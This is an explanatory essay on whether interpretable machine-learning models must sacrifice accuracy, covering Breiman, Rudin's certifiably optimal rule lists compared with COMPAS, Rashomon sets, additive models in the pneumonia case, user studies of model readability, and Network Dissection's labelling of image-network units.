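# The accuracy–interpretability trade-off and explaining models by their training data

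## The claimed trade-off and the terms needed to test it

A machine learning model turns an input into an output using a rule that a computer has fitted to examples. Some models are short enough to write on an index card, while others consist of billions of numbers. The accuracy–interpretability trade-off is the claim that the large, opaque models predict better, so anyone who wants a model that people can understand must accept more errors. Related research keeps the opaque model and tries to explain its outputs, for instance by tracing them to examples in its training data.

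Courts in the United States use software to predict whether a person will be arrested again after release. Suppose the person is 22 and has four prior offences. A rule list, meaning a model made of if-then lines that one reads from the top, might look like this (an invented example):

1. If the person has more than three prior offences, predict re-arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is under 21 and has at least one prior offence, predict re-arrest.
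3. Otherwise, predict no re-arrest.

The list predicts re-arrest because of line 1 alone. A defence lawyer can see that three priors instead of four would have changed the prediction, since a 22-year-old does not meet line 2 either. She can also see that the seriousness of the current charge plays no part, and she can check the number of priors for a clerk's typing error. But she cannot tell from the list why the cutoff is three, or whether a long record helps cause the next arrest.

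A large neural network given the same file multiplies the numbers in it by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. It repeats this through many layers until it outputs 0.88, an 88 percent chance of re-arrest. Anyone who has the network can print every weight, but no line of the printout corresponds to a reason for the prediction. A person can lower the number of priors, run the network again and see whether the output drops. This gives real knowledge about that one case but doesn't extend far beyond it, because a file with 130 yes-or-no entries has more than 10³⁹ possible versions.

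In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin reports that a list of three rules using age and past crimes is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that takes more than 130 factors. She uses "black box" both for functions too complicated to understand and for functions that a company keeps secret.

### Training, loss and what lies between input and output

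Rule lists and networks are both produced by training, in which an algorithm picks one model from a family of possible models because it does well on examples with known answers. Performance is measured by the loss, a number for how far a prediction is from the truth. The simplest loss for a yes-or-no question is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz define accuracy for the trade-off debate in terms of the average loss on data not used in training. The lower that average, the more accurate the model.

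An algorithm for rule lists can search through candidate lists. A network has far too many weights for that, so its training relies on the gradient: a list with one entry per weight, giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Each training step moves all the weights a little way against the gradient. With θ for the weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step,

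θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ).

This only works if the loss changes smoothly with the weights, which a loss of 0 or 1 does not. The usual choice is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the right answer. To get probabilities, the network first computes a logit for each possible answer, a raw score that can be any number, and then converts the logits z into probabilities by

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

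Logits of 2 for re-arrest and 0 for no re-arrest give the example's 0.88 probability of re-arrest. If police arrest the person again, the loss is about 0.13. If they don't, the loss is about 2.13, and the gradient from this one example is about seven times as large as it would be with a re-arrest.

To get from the file to the logits, the network's layers compute lists of numbers called representations. If two people's files produce similar lists at some layer, the layers after it will treat them similarly. Training determines what the numbers stand for, without any engineer choosing their meanings, and this causes most of the difficulty in interpreting a network.

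### Where the claim comes from

*Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (Breiman, 2001) is the best-known early statement of the trade-off. Breiman estimated that 98 percent of statisticians assumed a simple equation for how nature produced their data and then fitted its coefficients. The other 2 percent, including Breiman himself, treated nature's mechanism as unknown and judged a model by how well it predicted. He gave one of their tools, the decision tree, which sends each case down a branching series of questions, an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave another, the random forest, in which many such trees vote (he suggests 50 or 100), an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He called this conflict between accuracy and interpretability the Occam dilemma, writing that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods."

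Breiman compared a random forest with a single tree on ten data sets, and the forest made fewer errors on every one. The error fell from 12.4 to 3.4 percent in recognising letters, but only from 25.3 to 24.2 percent in predicting diabetes. These results are good evidence about CART, the 1984 algorithm he used to grow his trees, but much weaker evidence about small trees in general. CART picks its questions by rules of thumb and never searches for the best tree overall. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, objects that a good small tree may exist even where CART fails to find it, and adds that computers of the time could hardly have settled the question.

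Breiman rejected the choice between accuracy and interpretability, though people who cite him for the trade-off tend to leave this out. "The goal is not interpretability, but accurate information," he wrote, and he supported this with records of 155 hepatitis patients, each with 19 variables. Logistic regression, a simple equation that doctors know how to read, mispredicted survival in 17.4 percent of cases, and a random forest did so in 12.3 percent. The largest standardised coefficients in the regression belonged to variables 7 and 11, but a regression on those two alone had an error of 22.9 percent, worse than the 20.6 percent from predicting that every patient survives. Breiman then shuffled the values of one variable at a time and measured how much worse the forest did. This pointed to variables 12 and 17, and a forest using either one alone had an error of 14.3 percent. In this case,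 the regression's coefficients were easy to read but misleading, and experiments on the forest gave a better account of which variables mattered.

Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring firm Fair Isaac disputed the dilemma in a published comment on the paper. He described a readable scorecard that had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that the scorecard was an exception.

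The picture that most people in the field know came fifteen years later from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals, refers to "an inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability but gives no measurement or citation for it. The next day, David Gunning showed prospective applicants a slide presentation, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), with a chart that plots families of models by prediction accuracy and explainability. Deep learning is the most accurate and least explainable, and decision trees are the reverse. Neither axis has units, and a label on the slide reads "(notional)". Gunning and Aha published the chart in a journal in 2019, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. They also called it notional, and the wording had changed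 from "there is" a tension to "there seems to be" one.

The chart was not based on data, as Rudin had complained in 2018. She also doubted that anyone could produce it fairly, because it would compare a tree algorithm from 1984 with deep learning from 2018. The chart could still be right, but it should not count as a finding, although people have long treated it almost as one.

### Three positions

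The textbook view is still that more accurate models are harder to interpret. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey by Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), includes a chart much like DARPA's. The reasoning is that a complex model can represent patterns that a simple one cannot, but the same capacity makes it too hard for a reader to understand. The chart's caption adds an important qualification, which is that the chart assumes complex problems and that simple models are competitive on simpler ones.

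Rudin's 2018 paper calls it a myth that there is *necessarily* a trade-off. She does not say that every readable model matches every unreadable one. Her claim concerns mainly tables of data whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of missed payments, where she finds little difference between methods. She adds an argument from practice. In a project to predict electrical failures across New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed data set, while being able to read the models let her team find mistakes in the data and correct them, which gained more than any change of algorithm. Interpretability there led to accuracy. In 2025 she drew the boundary more sharply, between noisy problems, where the same inputs can go with different outcomes, and problems where the input settles the answer, such as whether a photograph contains a chair. For noisy problems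 she argues from Rashomon sets, the many different models with nearly the same error, some of which are likely to be simple. In vision and language she grants that very complex networks dominate. (Language sits oddly in the noiseless class, given how many different words can follow the same sentence.)

A third view describes the relation as a curve. Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, attributes it to Chris Olah, a researcher then at OpenAI who studied the insides of image networks, but warns that the write-up is his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs. On this view, very simple models are easy to read. Somewhat stronger ones are harder to read because they lack the capacity to form clean concepts and form muddled ones instead. Still stronger networks become readable again as their concepts get closer to those people use, at least until the networks pass human ability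 and their concepts become alien. Like DARPA's chart, the curve is a sketch without measured axes. It also went against the prevailing opinion in the field. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, recalls a decades-old conventional wisdom that understanding the inside of these models was impossible, and names Olah among the first to attempt it systematically.

Rudin and Olah contradict each other less than it seems, because they address different questions. Rudin asks how much accuracy someone loses by requiring a model to be readable before training it. Olah's curve describes how much a patient investigator could understand, after training, about networks that weren't built to be readable. One could accept both views, and also accept the textbook view for image recognition with the tools of 2016.

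### What "interpretable" can mean

Part of the disagreement is over the word. Grote and Buchholz start from a division by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton between transparency, which is insight into how the model works, and interpretability after the fact, which is a reason for an output that need not reveal the mechanism. Lipton split transparency further, and his distinctions matter for everything that follows:

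- **A person can simulate the whole model**, working through it by hand in reasonable time. The three-line rule list passes. A tree with ten thousand branches does not, though each branch is plain.
- **A person can read the parts.** In a linear model with a thousand named variables, each coefficient has a meaning, yet nobody could hold the sum in their head.
- **A person can understand the training procedure**, for instance by knowing that it always arrives at the same best solution. Ordinary linear regression usually qualifies. For networks the procedure is short and public, but it doesn't fix the result: Breiman trained one small network 100 times from different random starts and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

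A trade-off exists only relative to one of these measures, or to another that a researcher names. For example, in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) write that accuracy almost always trades off against sparsity, meaning the use of few variables or rules, especially in very small models. They also write that there is no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Both statements can hold because Rudin does not equate interpretability with sparsity. For her, an interpretable model has a constrained form that makes it useful to someone or consistent with what experts know about the domain, and the right constraint varies by domain.

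That flexibility is reasonable, but it lets either side choose a comparison that favors its view. If a five-rule model isn't accurate enough but a fifty-rule one is, a defender of interpretable models can call fifty rules interpretable and claim that no accuracy was ever lost. A believer in the trade-off can compare a deep network with the crudest simple model available. A fair test has to fix what counts as interpretable first, and then compare the best model that qualifies with the best model of any kind on the same unseen data. Grote and Buchholz add that even when the two aims conflict, a genuine trade-off requires a hard choice, with neither option as good as the other in every relevant respect.

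Testing whether people understand a given model requires experiments with people, as Gunning and Aha insisted. Such experiments are rare. A team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory reviewed 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found 126 (0.7 percent) that had validated their methods with people.

### Two ways to explain, and three things to ask

A model is interpretable by design if its structure, fixed before training, lets a person read how it reaches an output. A post hoc explanation is an account of a model that a separate method produces after training. It is often a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Mumuni and Mumuni warn that a post hoc explanation may not reflect how the model actually reaches its output, and that the constraints that make a model interpretable by design may reduce its accuracy.

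Rudin's main objection to post hoc explanations is that they may not be faithful to the model. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, repeat a common requirement that an explanation be intelligible and describe the model's behaviour accurately over the whole range of inputs. Matching the model's outputs on real cases is not enough to meet it. Rudin imagines a black box that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so an imitation model that uses race could agree with the black box on nearly every real person. Its explanation, that the model predicts re-arrest because the person is black, would still be false, because the black box does not use race. Changing race in the file while leaving age and criminal history alone would expose the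 error, since only the imitation's output would change. "Faithful" here therefore means that an explanation correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the model or its input.

Rudin goes further and writes that post hoc explanations "must be wrong", since a perfect one would be the original model. The argument is sound against an explanation that imitates the entire model, but it is weaker against a narrower statement, such as "without this word the answer would have been no", which can be exactly true even though it leaves out nearly everything about the model.

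Narrow statements of this kind answer one of three questions:

- Which parts of the input mattered? Here the test is to change them and run the model again. A common answer for images is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that weighed most. Rudin shows maps for one photograph of a dog, with the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the evidence for "transverse flute", and the two look essentially the same. Knowing where a network looked does not amount to knowing what it made of what was there.
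- Which internal features mattered? A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes in its representations. An investigator can suppress it and see whether the output moves.
- Which training examples mattered? The direct test is to train again without them. Because that is expensive, researchers often estimate the result, for example with influence functions, or look for training examples whose representations resemble that of the input.

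A reader can answer the first two questions by looking at the rule list from the start of this section, because the one rule that applies to a case names the input and is also the mechanism. The list is no more help than the network with the third question. The rule "more than three prior offences" doesn't identify the people whose records set the threshold at three, and finding them would require removing records and fitting the list again. This takes little computation for three rules but is usually infeasible for a large language model.

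## Simple and complex models on tables of data

The three-rule model that Rudin set against COMPAS came from CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), an algorithm that searches for the best short rule list and proves that it has found it. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, ran it on court records from Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica had used to investigate COMPAS. Their list predicts whether a person will face a new charge within two years:

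1. If the person is male and 18 to 20 years old, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

Line 1 gives a yes to a 19-year-old man with no record at all, while a 19-year-old woman with three priors gets a no. Anyone can see this and object to it. (Rudin describes the model as using only age and past crimes, which leaves out sex.)

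### How CORELS searches

From six attributes of each person, Angelino and colleagues made 13 yes-or-no features, and from these about 122 conditions that combine at most two features each. There are 1.8 million ways to put three of those conditions in order, and 25 billion ways to put five in order. CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

(share of training records the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules),

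where λ is the price of a rule. At the setting used here, λ = 0.005, a rule has to lower the training error by at least half a percentage point to earn its place. That is about 31 people out of the 6,200 in each training set.

CORELS rules out most lists without evaluating them. Suppose it has fixed the first two rules. The first rule that fits a person decides the prediction, so later rules can't correct the mistakes of the first two. Those mistakes, plus λ for each rule so far, set a lower limit on the value of every list that begins this way. If CORELS already has a complete list with a value below that limit, it discards every list that begins with those two rules. It also drops rules that cover too few people to offset the λ they add, and when several orderings of the same rules cover the same people, it keeps only the best. Rudin reports that the search on the Broward data took under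 a minute.

The proof of optimality holds only for the training records, for lists built from these 122 conditions, and for this λ. But it shows whether a small model that predicts badly is the best possible small model, which CART does not.

### The comparison with COMPAS

Angelino and colleagues split the 6,907 people with complete records into ten parts. For each part, CORELS learned a list from the other nine, and they tested that list on the part left out. The lists were right 66.5 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points across the parts. COMPAS, which gives scores from 1 to 10, was right 66.0 percent of the time when a score of 5 or more counted as a yes. The difference is about 35 people, which could easily be due to chance.

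COMPAS is an odd example of a complex model, though. Experts designed it by hand from surveys, and Rudin notes that, based on its documentation, it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. The result is good evidence that courts gain no accuracy from a secret formula with over 130 inputs, but weak evidence about forests and neural networks. The CORELS lists also matched random forests on the same records, which is the relevant finding for those models.

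Both tools also wrongly predict a new charge far more often for black defendants than for white ones. ProPublica had fitted a linear model that used race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin considers this the kind of mistake that unfaithful explanations encourage. With the rule list, readers can see where the difference in errors could come from. The list uses youth and past crimes to predict a new charge, and black defendants in these records tend to be younger and have 4.4 past crimes on average, against 2.6 for white defendants. When Angelino and colleagues gave CORELS conditions that mention race, none of the best lists used them. The list could still be unfair. If police arrest some groups more readily than others, a critic could object to counting past crimes at all, though both sides would be able to read the rule they were arguing about.

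Rudin's case for readable models also rests on how people enter a model's inputs and use its score. If clerks mistype one answer in a hundred, 73 percent of forms with 130 answers contain an error, compared with 3 percent of forms that ask only for age, sex and priors. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to take it into account themselves, which is hard to do without knowing how the score was calculated. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know it is left out.

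She explains why such models remain rare. A company that charges for each prediction can't easily charge for a model that fits in three lines of text. Building a good readable model also takes more computation and more knowledge of the domain than running a standard black-box method, and many organisations have nobody trained to do it.

### Why a simple model often exists

The Broward result might be luck. Rudin's reason to expect it more generally is the Rashomon set, which for a class of models F, a loss L and a small margin ε is

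R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best model in F) + ε }.

The Broward lists are some evidence that such a set is large there. CORELS found three rules on about seven of the ten training sets, and on about three it added a fourth for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three priors. Swapping a tenth of the records could change which list CORELS chose, so several lists must have been nearly tied.

The argument starts from the randomness of individual outcomes. Suppose that 70 percent of people with a certain kind of record face a new charge. A model that estimates their risk at exactly 0.70 still has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, because individual outcomes vary. A model that estimates the risk at 0.65 has an expected squared error of 0.2125. Misjudging the risk by five points adds only 0.0025 to the 0.21 that comes from randomness, so many different models have nearly the same error.

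Simple functions can closely approximate complicated ones. Suppose that in the best possible model, risk falls along a smooth curve from 70 percent at age 18 to 20 percent at age 70. A step function with five steps, each covering ten percentage points of risk, can stay within five points of that curve. It adds at most 0.0025 to the squared error and can be written as five if-then rules.

The general version replaces the curve with a ball, meaning all the functions within some distance δ of a central one. If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain such a ball, and every complex function has a simple one within δ of it, then the simple function nearest the centre is in the ball and therefore in the Rashomon set. In 2025 Rudin added that a set with room for several separate balls contains several different simple models, so an analyst can choose among them. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine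 Learning Models* (2019) proves that, under stated assumptions, some model from the simpler class is about as accurate as the best model in the larger class and has a better guarantee of performance on new data.

Noise also helps simple models indirectly. *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026) summarises research on the Rashomon ratio, the fraction of models in a class that are nearly optimal. Noisy labels widen the gap between performance on training data and on new data, which leads analysts to choose simpler classes, where the ratio is higher.

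### Telling two models apart

Models can also look equally good because the test is too small, which people easily confuse with the argument from noise. At 70 percent accuracy on 5,000 test cases, the standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 5000) ≈ 0.0065,

or 0.65 percentage points. If an analyst tests two models on separate samples of this size, the standard error of the difference is 0.92 points, and a gap of one point means very little.

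Testing both models on the same cases makes the comparison more precise, because the cases where both are right or both are wrong cancel out. If 10 percent of the cases are predicted correctly by only one model, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.45 points, and a one-point gap is barely detectable. At 20 percent, the standard error is 0.63 points, and the gap is again hard to distinguish from chance.

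This limit comes from the size of the test set, and more data removes it. With 500,000 cases, the standard error of one model's accuracy is 0.065 percentage points. Over a million defendants, a one-point difference in accuracy is a difference of 10,000 correct predictions, whether or not a test on 5,000 defendants could have detected it. The Rashomon argument is that the true difference is small, and failing to measure a difference is not enough to establish that.

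### When the argument fails

The argument is most likely to fail at the approximation stage. The staircase needed five steps for one variable. If ten variables interacted, so that the effect of each depended on the values of all the others, the same precision could take 5¹⁰ cells, nearly ten million, and no one could read the result. Having many good models doesn't by itself guarantee that any of them is readable. Breiman's 32 distinct networks had about the same test error, but all of them could be equally opaque.

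The argument from noise is also weak where the input determines the answer, as in recognising a chair in a photograph. Even after a simple model is proved to exist, it must still be found, and finding the best sparse model is computationally hard in general. CORELS can do so only on problems of moderate size.

A large Rashomon set also has a drawback for readable models. *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* points out that when the Rashomon ratio is large, the model an analyst ends up with reflects random variation in the data. A judge who reads line 2 of the Broward list should not treat its ages as a discovery about young adults, because Angelino and colleagues chose the age bands before the search and the training sample affected which bands made it into the list. In the ten-part test, the lists from about seven of the training sets predicted yes for people aged 21 to 22 with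 two or three priors, while the lists from about three predicted yes for people aged 21 to 25 with the same number of priors.

*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) offers some reassurance that the set of good models changes less between populations than the best model does. It proves that a model within ε/2 of the best on one population is within ε of the best on another, as long as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the populations (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) is at most ε²/8. For error rates, this holds because so small a shift changes any model's error by at most ε/4, and hence the gap between two models by at most ε/2. The condition is strict, since a margin of two percentage points allows a divergence of only 0.00005, which means that roughly half a percent of the populations' members may differ. Data from a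 different county would very likely differ by more than that. In experiments on four data sets, however, the set of good models stayed much the same when it was fully recomputed after some records were altered.

### Additive models and the pneumonia case

Rule lists work well when a few yes-or-no conditions carry most of the information. With dozens of numerical variables, the more usual readable choice is an additive model, which computes

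score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ).

Each f is a curve for one variable, and a person can print all the curves and read off what each variable contributes. In a linear model, every curve is a straight line. In a general additive model, the risk from age can rise, level off and rise again. For a yes-or-no outcome, the score is a logit that the model converts into a probability.

Explainable boosting machines, or EBMs, are a widely used modern version of the generalized additive model. Training cycles through the variables in small steps, building each variable's curve from many tiny decision trees that use only that variable. An EBM can also include a limited number of terms for pairs of variables, which a reader can inspect as heat maps. It cannot represent interactions among three or more variables.

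The best-known argument for such models comes from medicine. In the 1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones at home. A neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one, so guessing gets 0.5. But a rule-learning program trained on the same records learned the rule that asthma *lowers* a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

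The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals knew that asthma made pneumonia dangerous and sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did better than the average patient. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have taken away the treatment that kept them alive. The network had presumably learned the same pattern, and nobody could tell what other patterns like it the network had learned, so the researchers decided not to use it on patients.

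In 2015, Rich Caruana, who had worked on the network, returned to the problem with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Their additive model with pairwise terms reached an AUC of 0.858 on the pneumonia data, slightly above a random forest's 0.846. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, but a doctor could see this on the term's graph and redraw or remove it.

A held-out test set would not have caught the problem, because the asthma patients in it had received the same intensive care, and the asthma rule made predictions about them more accurate. Accuracy on past data was the wrong measure for a decision that would change patients' care. But the graph shows only that the model assigns a lower risk to patients with asthma, and it took medical knowledge to see why that was dangerous. Deleting the asthma column and retraining the model might not remove the whole effect,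 because other variables are correlated with asthma.

### Measurements across many data sets

It takes many data sets to show how often readable models match complex ones in accuracy. A 2022 study compared the two kinds on 90 data sets, all of them tables with a yes-or-no outcome. The readable models were decision trees, rule sets and logistic regressions with at most seven elements each (nodes, rules or coefficients). The complex models were random forests, support vector machines, neural networks with one hidden layer, and trees, rule sets and regressions with more than 50 elements.

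The best black box beat the best readable model on 62 of the 90 data sets. The gap was small on most of them, but the black box did much better on a few and the readable model did much better on a few others. Black boxes had the largest advantage where no straight boundary could separate the two outcomes. Their advantage was smaller where more of the data was noise, as expected from the Rashomon argument.

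The design slightly favours the black boxes. The researchers picked the best model on each side by its test-set score, and the side with more candidates is more likely to include one that scored well by chance. The limit of seven elements is also severe, and they tested no additive models with flexible curves. They did find that a small model trained to imitate the best black box did slightly better on average than one trained on the original data, perhaps because the black box had smoothed out some of the noise.

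Rudin suggests a law that would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Because the gap in these figures is small but present on most data sets, a seller could often avoid the ban by showing that a black box is a fraction of a point more accurate. Her weaker proposal, which would require anyone introducing a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task, would at least make the gap public.

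The largest recent benchmark, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), ranks interpretable methods only against each other. It tested 16 methods on 216 real data sets, nine of the methods on 137 regression problems (predicting a number) and seven on 79 classification problems (predicting a yes or no). Because it included no black boxes, it doesn't show how these methods compare with a random forest or a neural network.

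In regression, there was a clear ranking, with EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, at the top and ordinary linear models near the bottom. In classification, EBMs had a slight edge, but the methods' results overlapped too much to give a stable ranking. The exception was naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, which did badly nearly everywhere.

The regression result shows how much the apparent trade-off depends on which readable model is chosen for the comparison. Billa and colleagues use "interpretable" broadly, though. They allow trees up to six questions deep, which can have 64 endpoints, and they include k-nearest neighbours, a method that predicts from the most similar training cases, because its procedure is easy to follow. They choose not to compare interpretability across such different methods and measure it only within a family, for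 instance by the number of nodes in a tree. They also found that methods that search for very sparse models take much longer to train.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) does report a gap in accuracy between simple and complex models, although it is mainly a study of explanations. It used 13 real data sets, eight of them classification problems, with 20 random splits each. Four families of black box (random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines) had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model with smooth curves and 0.883 for a linear model. Using smooth curves instead of straight lines thus closed half of the gap between the linear model and the black boxes. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the other half to interactions between variables, which their additive model cannot represent.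 An EBM with pairwise terms might have closed some of the remaining gap, but they did not test one.

An AUC gap of 0.017 means that, out of 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case, the black boxes ranked about 17 more correctly. The best black box for each data set would presumably have done better than the average of four. The published intervals, about 0.004 either way, cover only the variation between random splits, and a different eight data sets could easily give a different gap. Selbæk and Hammer also chose tables with many continuous measurements and left out any in which more than 60 percent of the columns were yes-or-no, so the result is less informative about data like the 13 binary features in the Broward study.

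SHAP is a popular post hoc method that divides each of a black box's predictions into contributions from the individual inputs. In their main experiment, Selbæk and Hammer averaged these contributions into one curve per variable and used the sum of the curves as a model. It reached an AUC of 0.895, about the same as the additive model they had fitted directly. People who keep the black box and explain it with one curve per variable therefore learn roughly as much as they could have learned from an additive model, and they don't see the interactions that made the black box more accurate. The black box still uses those interactions to predict, so someone who cares only about the predictions loses nothing.

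Text is a harder test for readable models because a single word means little without its neighbours. *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off* (2025) compares several readable and black-box models at inferring a reviewer's rating from the written review. Performance generally rose as interpretability fell, but some readable models did better than more opaque ones. The ranking depends on a composite interpretability score devised for the comparison, so a different score could reorder the models in the middle. Predicting a rating is also a far narrower task than producing text, which Steerling-8B, a language model built around named concepts, has to do.

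### Whether people understand the readable models

All of these benchmarks rest on an assumption about which models are readable. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), tested that assumption with 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in real estate. The school workers saw models that predict whether a Portuguese student will fail the final year, and the real estate workers saw models that predict whether a house near Seattle will sell for at least $645,000.

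Each participant worked with one readable model and one black box. The readable model was either a decision tree with its diagram or a linear regression with its formula. The black box was a random forest, with or without a SHAP chart. For each model, the participant predicted its output for one student or house and then named the feature that had the most influence on its predictions overall.

Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between readable models and black boxes on either task. Participants rated the readable models as more confusing. Among the school workers, those who saw the forest without a SHAP chart were best at predicting its output. Those who saw the tree did worst on the question about the most important feature, because many picked the feature at the top of the diagram or at one of its ends. Bell and colleagues suggest that extra detail overloads people, and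 that users can learn what a system does without learning how it works, as they do with a television.

They also suggest that a black box may be both the most accurate and the most explainable option, but their results support this claim less well. In both fields, the best black box and the best readable model were within about a point of each other in overall accuracy. The black boxes had one large advantage, which was in housing, among the quarter of houses that a model ranks highest. There, 85 percent of the picks by XGBoost (a boosted-tree method) were correct, compared with 78 percent for the best readable model. But the survey participants saw the random forest, not XGBoost, and on that measure the random forest only tied with the better of the survey's two readable models in both housing and education.

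A bigger problem with the tasks is that every participant, whatever the model, saw a summary of how much each feature mattered overall. The people with the forest therefore had the answer to the second question in front of them, with no diagram to distract them. On the first question, a teacher can often guess what a sensible model will predict about a student without consulting the model. Bell and colleagues also used only four profiles, and they concede that some participants thought the second question was about the individual case. The study shows that people given a tree diagram won't necessarily use it well, but it gives little reason to think that a defence lawyer could check a forest's prediction as easily as they could check a three-line list.

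An earlier experiment, closer to the lawyer's task, found the opposite. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) asked people recruited online to work out a model's output for a given input, and then what the output would be if the input changed. They did better with decision trees and logistic regression than with neural networks. The two results are compatible because a small tree is easier to follow than a network's arithmetic, but people may not need to follow either just to guess a typical output. The 2019 result also depends on the models' size, and a very large tree could well be harder to follow than a small network.

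The format of a readable model can also matter. In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman showed people the same model in two logically equivalent forms. One was a list of conditions, any of which was enough for a yes, and the other was a table of points to add up. People relied more on the points table and made more serious errors with it. When the researchers replaced the whole-number points with decimals, which made the table look more complicated, people behaved much as they did with the conditions. The Broward list could also be written in either form, since all three of its rules predict yes, so a court that adopted it would have to decide which version to show judges.

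## Labelling the units of trained networks

Every model in those experiments used named columns, such as age or number of priors. A network that recognises photographs works from pixels, and nobody has named the numbers it computes along the way. Some researchers try to name them after the network has been trained, without changing its weights. If that works, some very accurate networks are less opaque than they look, and the trade-off is smaller than the textbook view suggests.

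### Scoring units against labelled pictures

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the naming for image networks. The layers they studied consist of units, each of which applies one small set of weights at every position in the picture. The result is a coarse grid called an activation map, with high numbers wherever the unit responds strongly. For the names, Bau and colleagues merged five collections of pictures in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials, or had labelled the whole picture as a scene or a texture. For each unit, they then

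1. ran all the pictures through the network and collected the activation maps;
2. found the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions;
3. enlarged each map to the size of its picture and marked the pixels above the threshold;
4. compared the marked pixels with the labelled ones, for more than a thousand concepts in turn.

The score for a unit and a concept is

IoU = (pixels both marked and labelled) / (pixels marked, labelled or both),

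added up over the pictures. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 1,500, and 500 pixels are in both groups, the score is 500/2,000 = 0.25. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for its best-scoring concept if the score was above 0.04.

A threshold of 0.04 is low. A unit that marks as many pixels as the concept covers can pass even if only 8 percent of the pixels it marks belong to the concept. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even the best units shown score at most 0.30, that only a small fraction of units pass even in the network with the most detectors, and that about three quarters of the concepts match no unit at all. Still, 0.04 is well above chance, since random overlap would give a score of roughly 0.0025 for a concept that covers 0.5 percent of the pixels.

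Bau and colleagues also asked raters to judge the labels of units that people could interpret. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels, compared with 91 percent of labels that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 82 percent of the human labels but only 37 percent of the automatic ones, because the picture collections have few words for low-level patterns.

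### Mixing the units

A label on a unit would mean little if any random mixture of units could earn one too, as earlier research had suggested. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the representation in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which has 256 units. With only two units, a and b, a rotation could produce

r₁ = 0.8a + 0.6b and r₂ = −0.6a + 0.8b.

If a responds to lamps and b to dogs, r₁ is high for either. But no information is lost, since 0.8r₁ − 0.6r₂ equals a. Once the next layer's weights include this correction, the new network gives the same answer as the old one on every picture.

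After a random rotation of all 256 units, the number of distinct concepts that had a detector fell by 80 percent. Partial rotations destroyed fewer detectors. Accuracy stayed the same by construction.

This result is a counterexample to the trade-off as a general law. The two networks have identical outputs, and so the same accuracy, yet one has detectors for five times as many concepts as the other. But Bau and colleagues only showed that a readable layer can be made harder to read without changing the outputs. Making an unreadable layer readable is possible only if a readable version exists, and someone would still have to find it.

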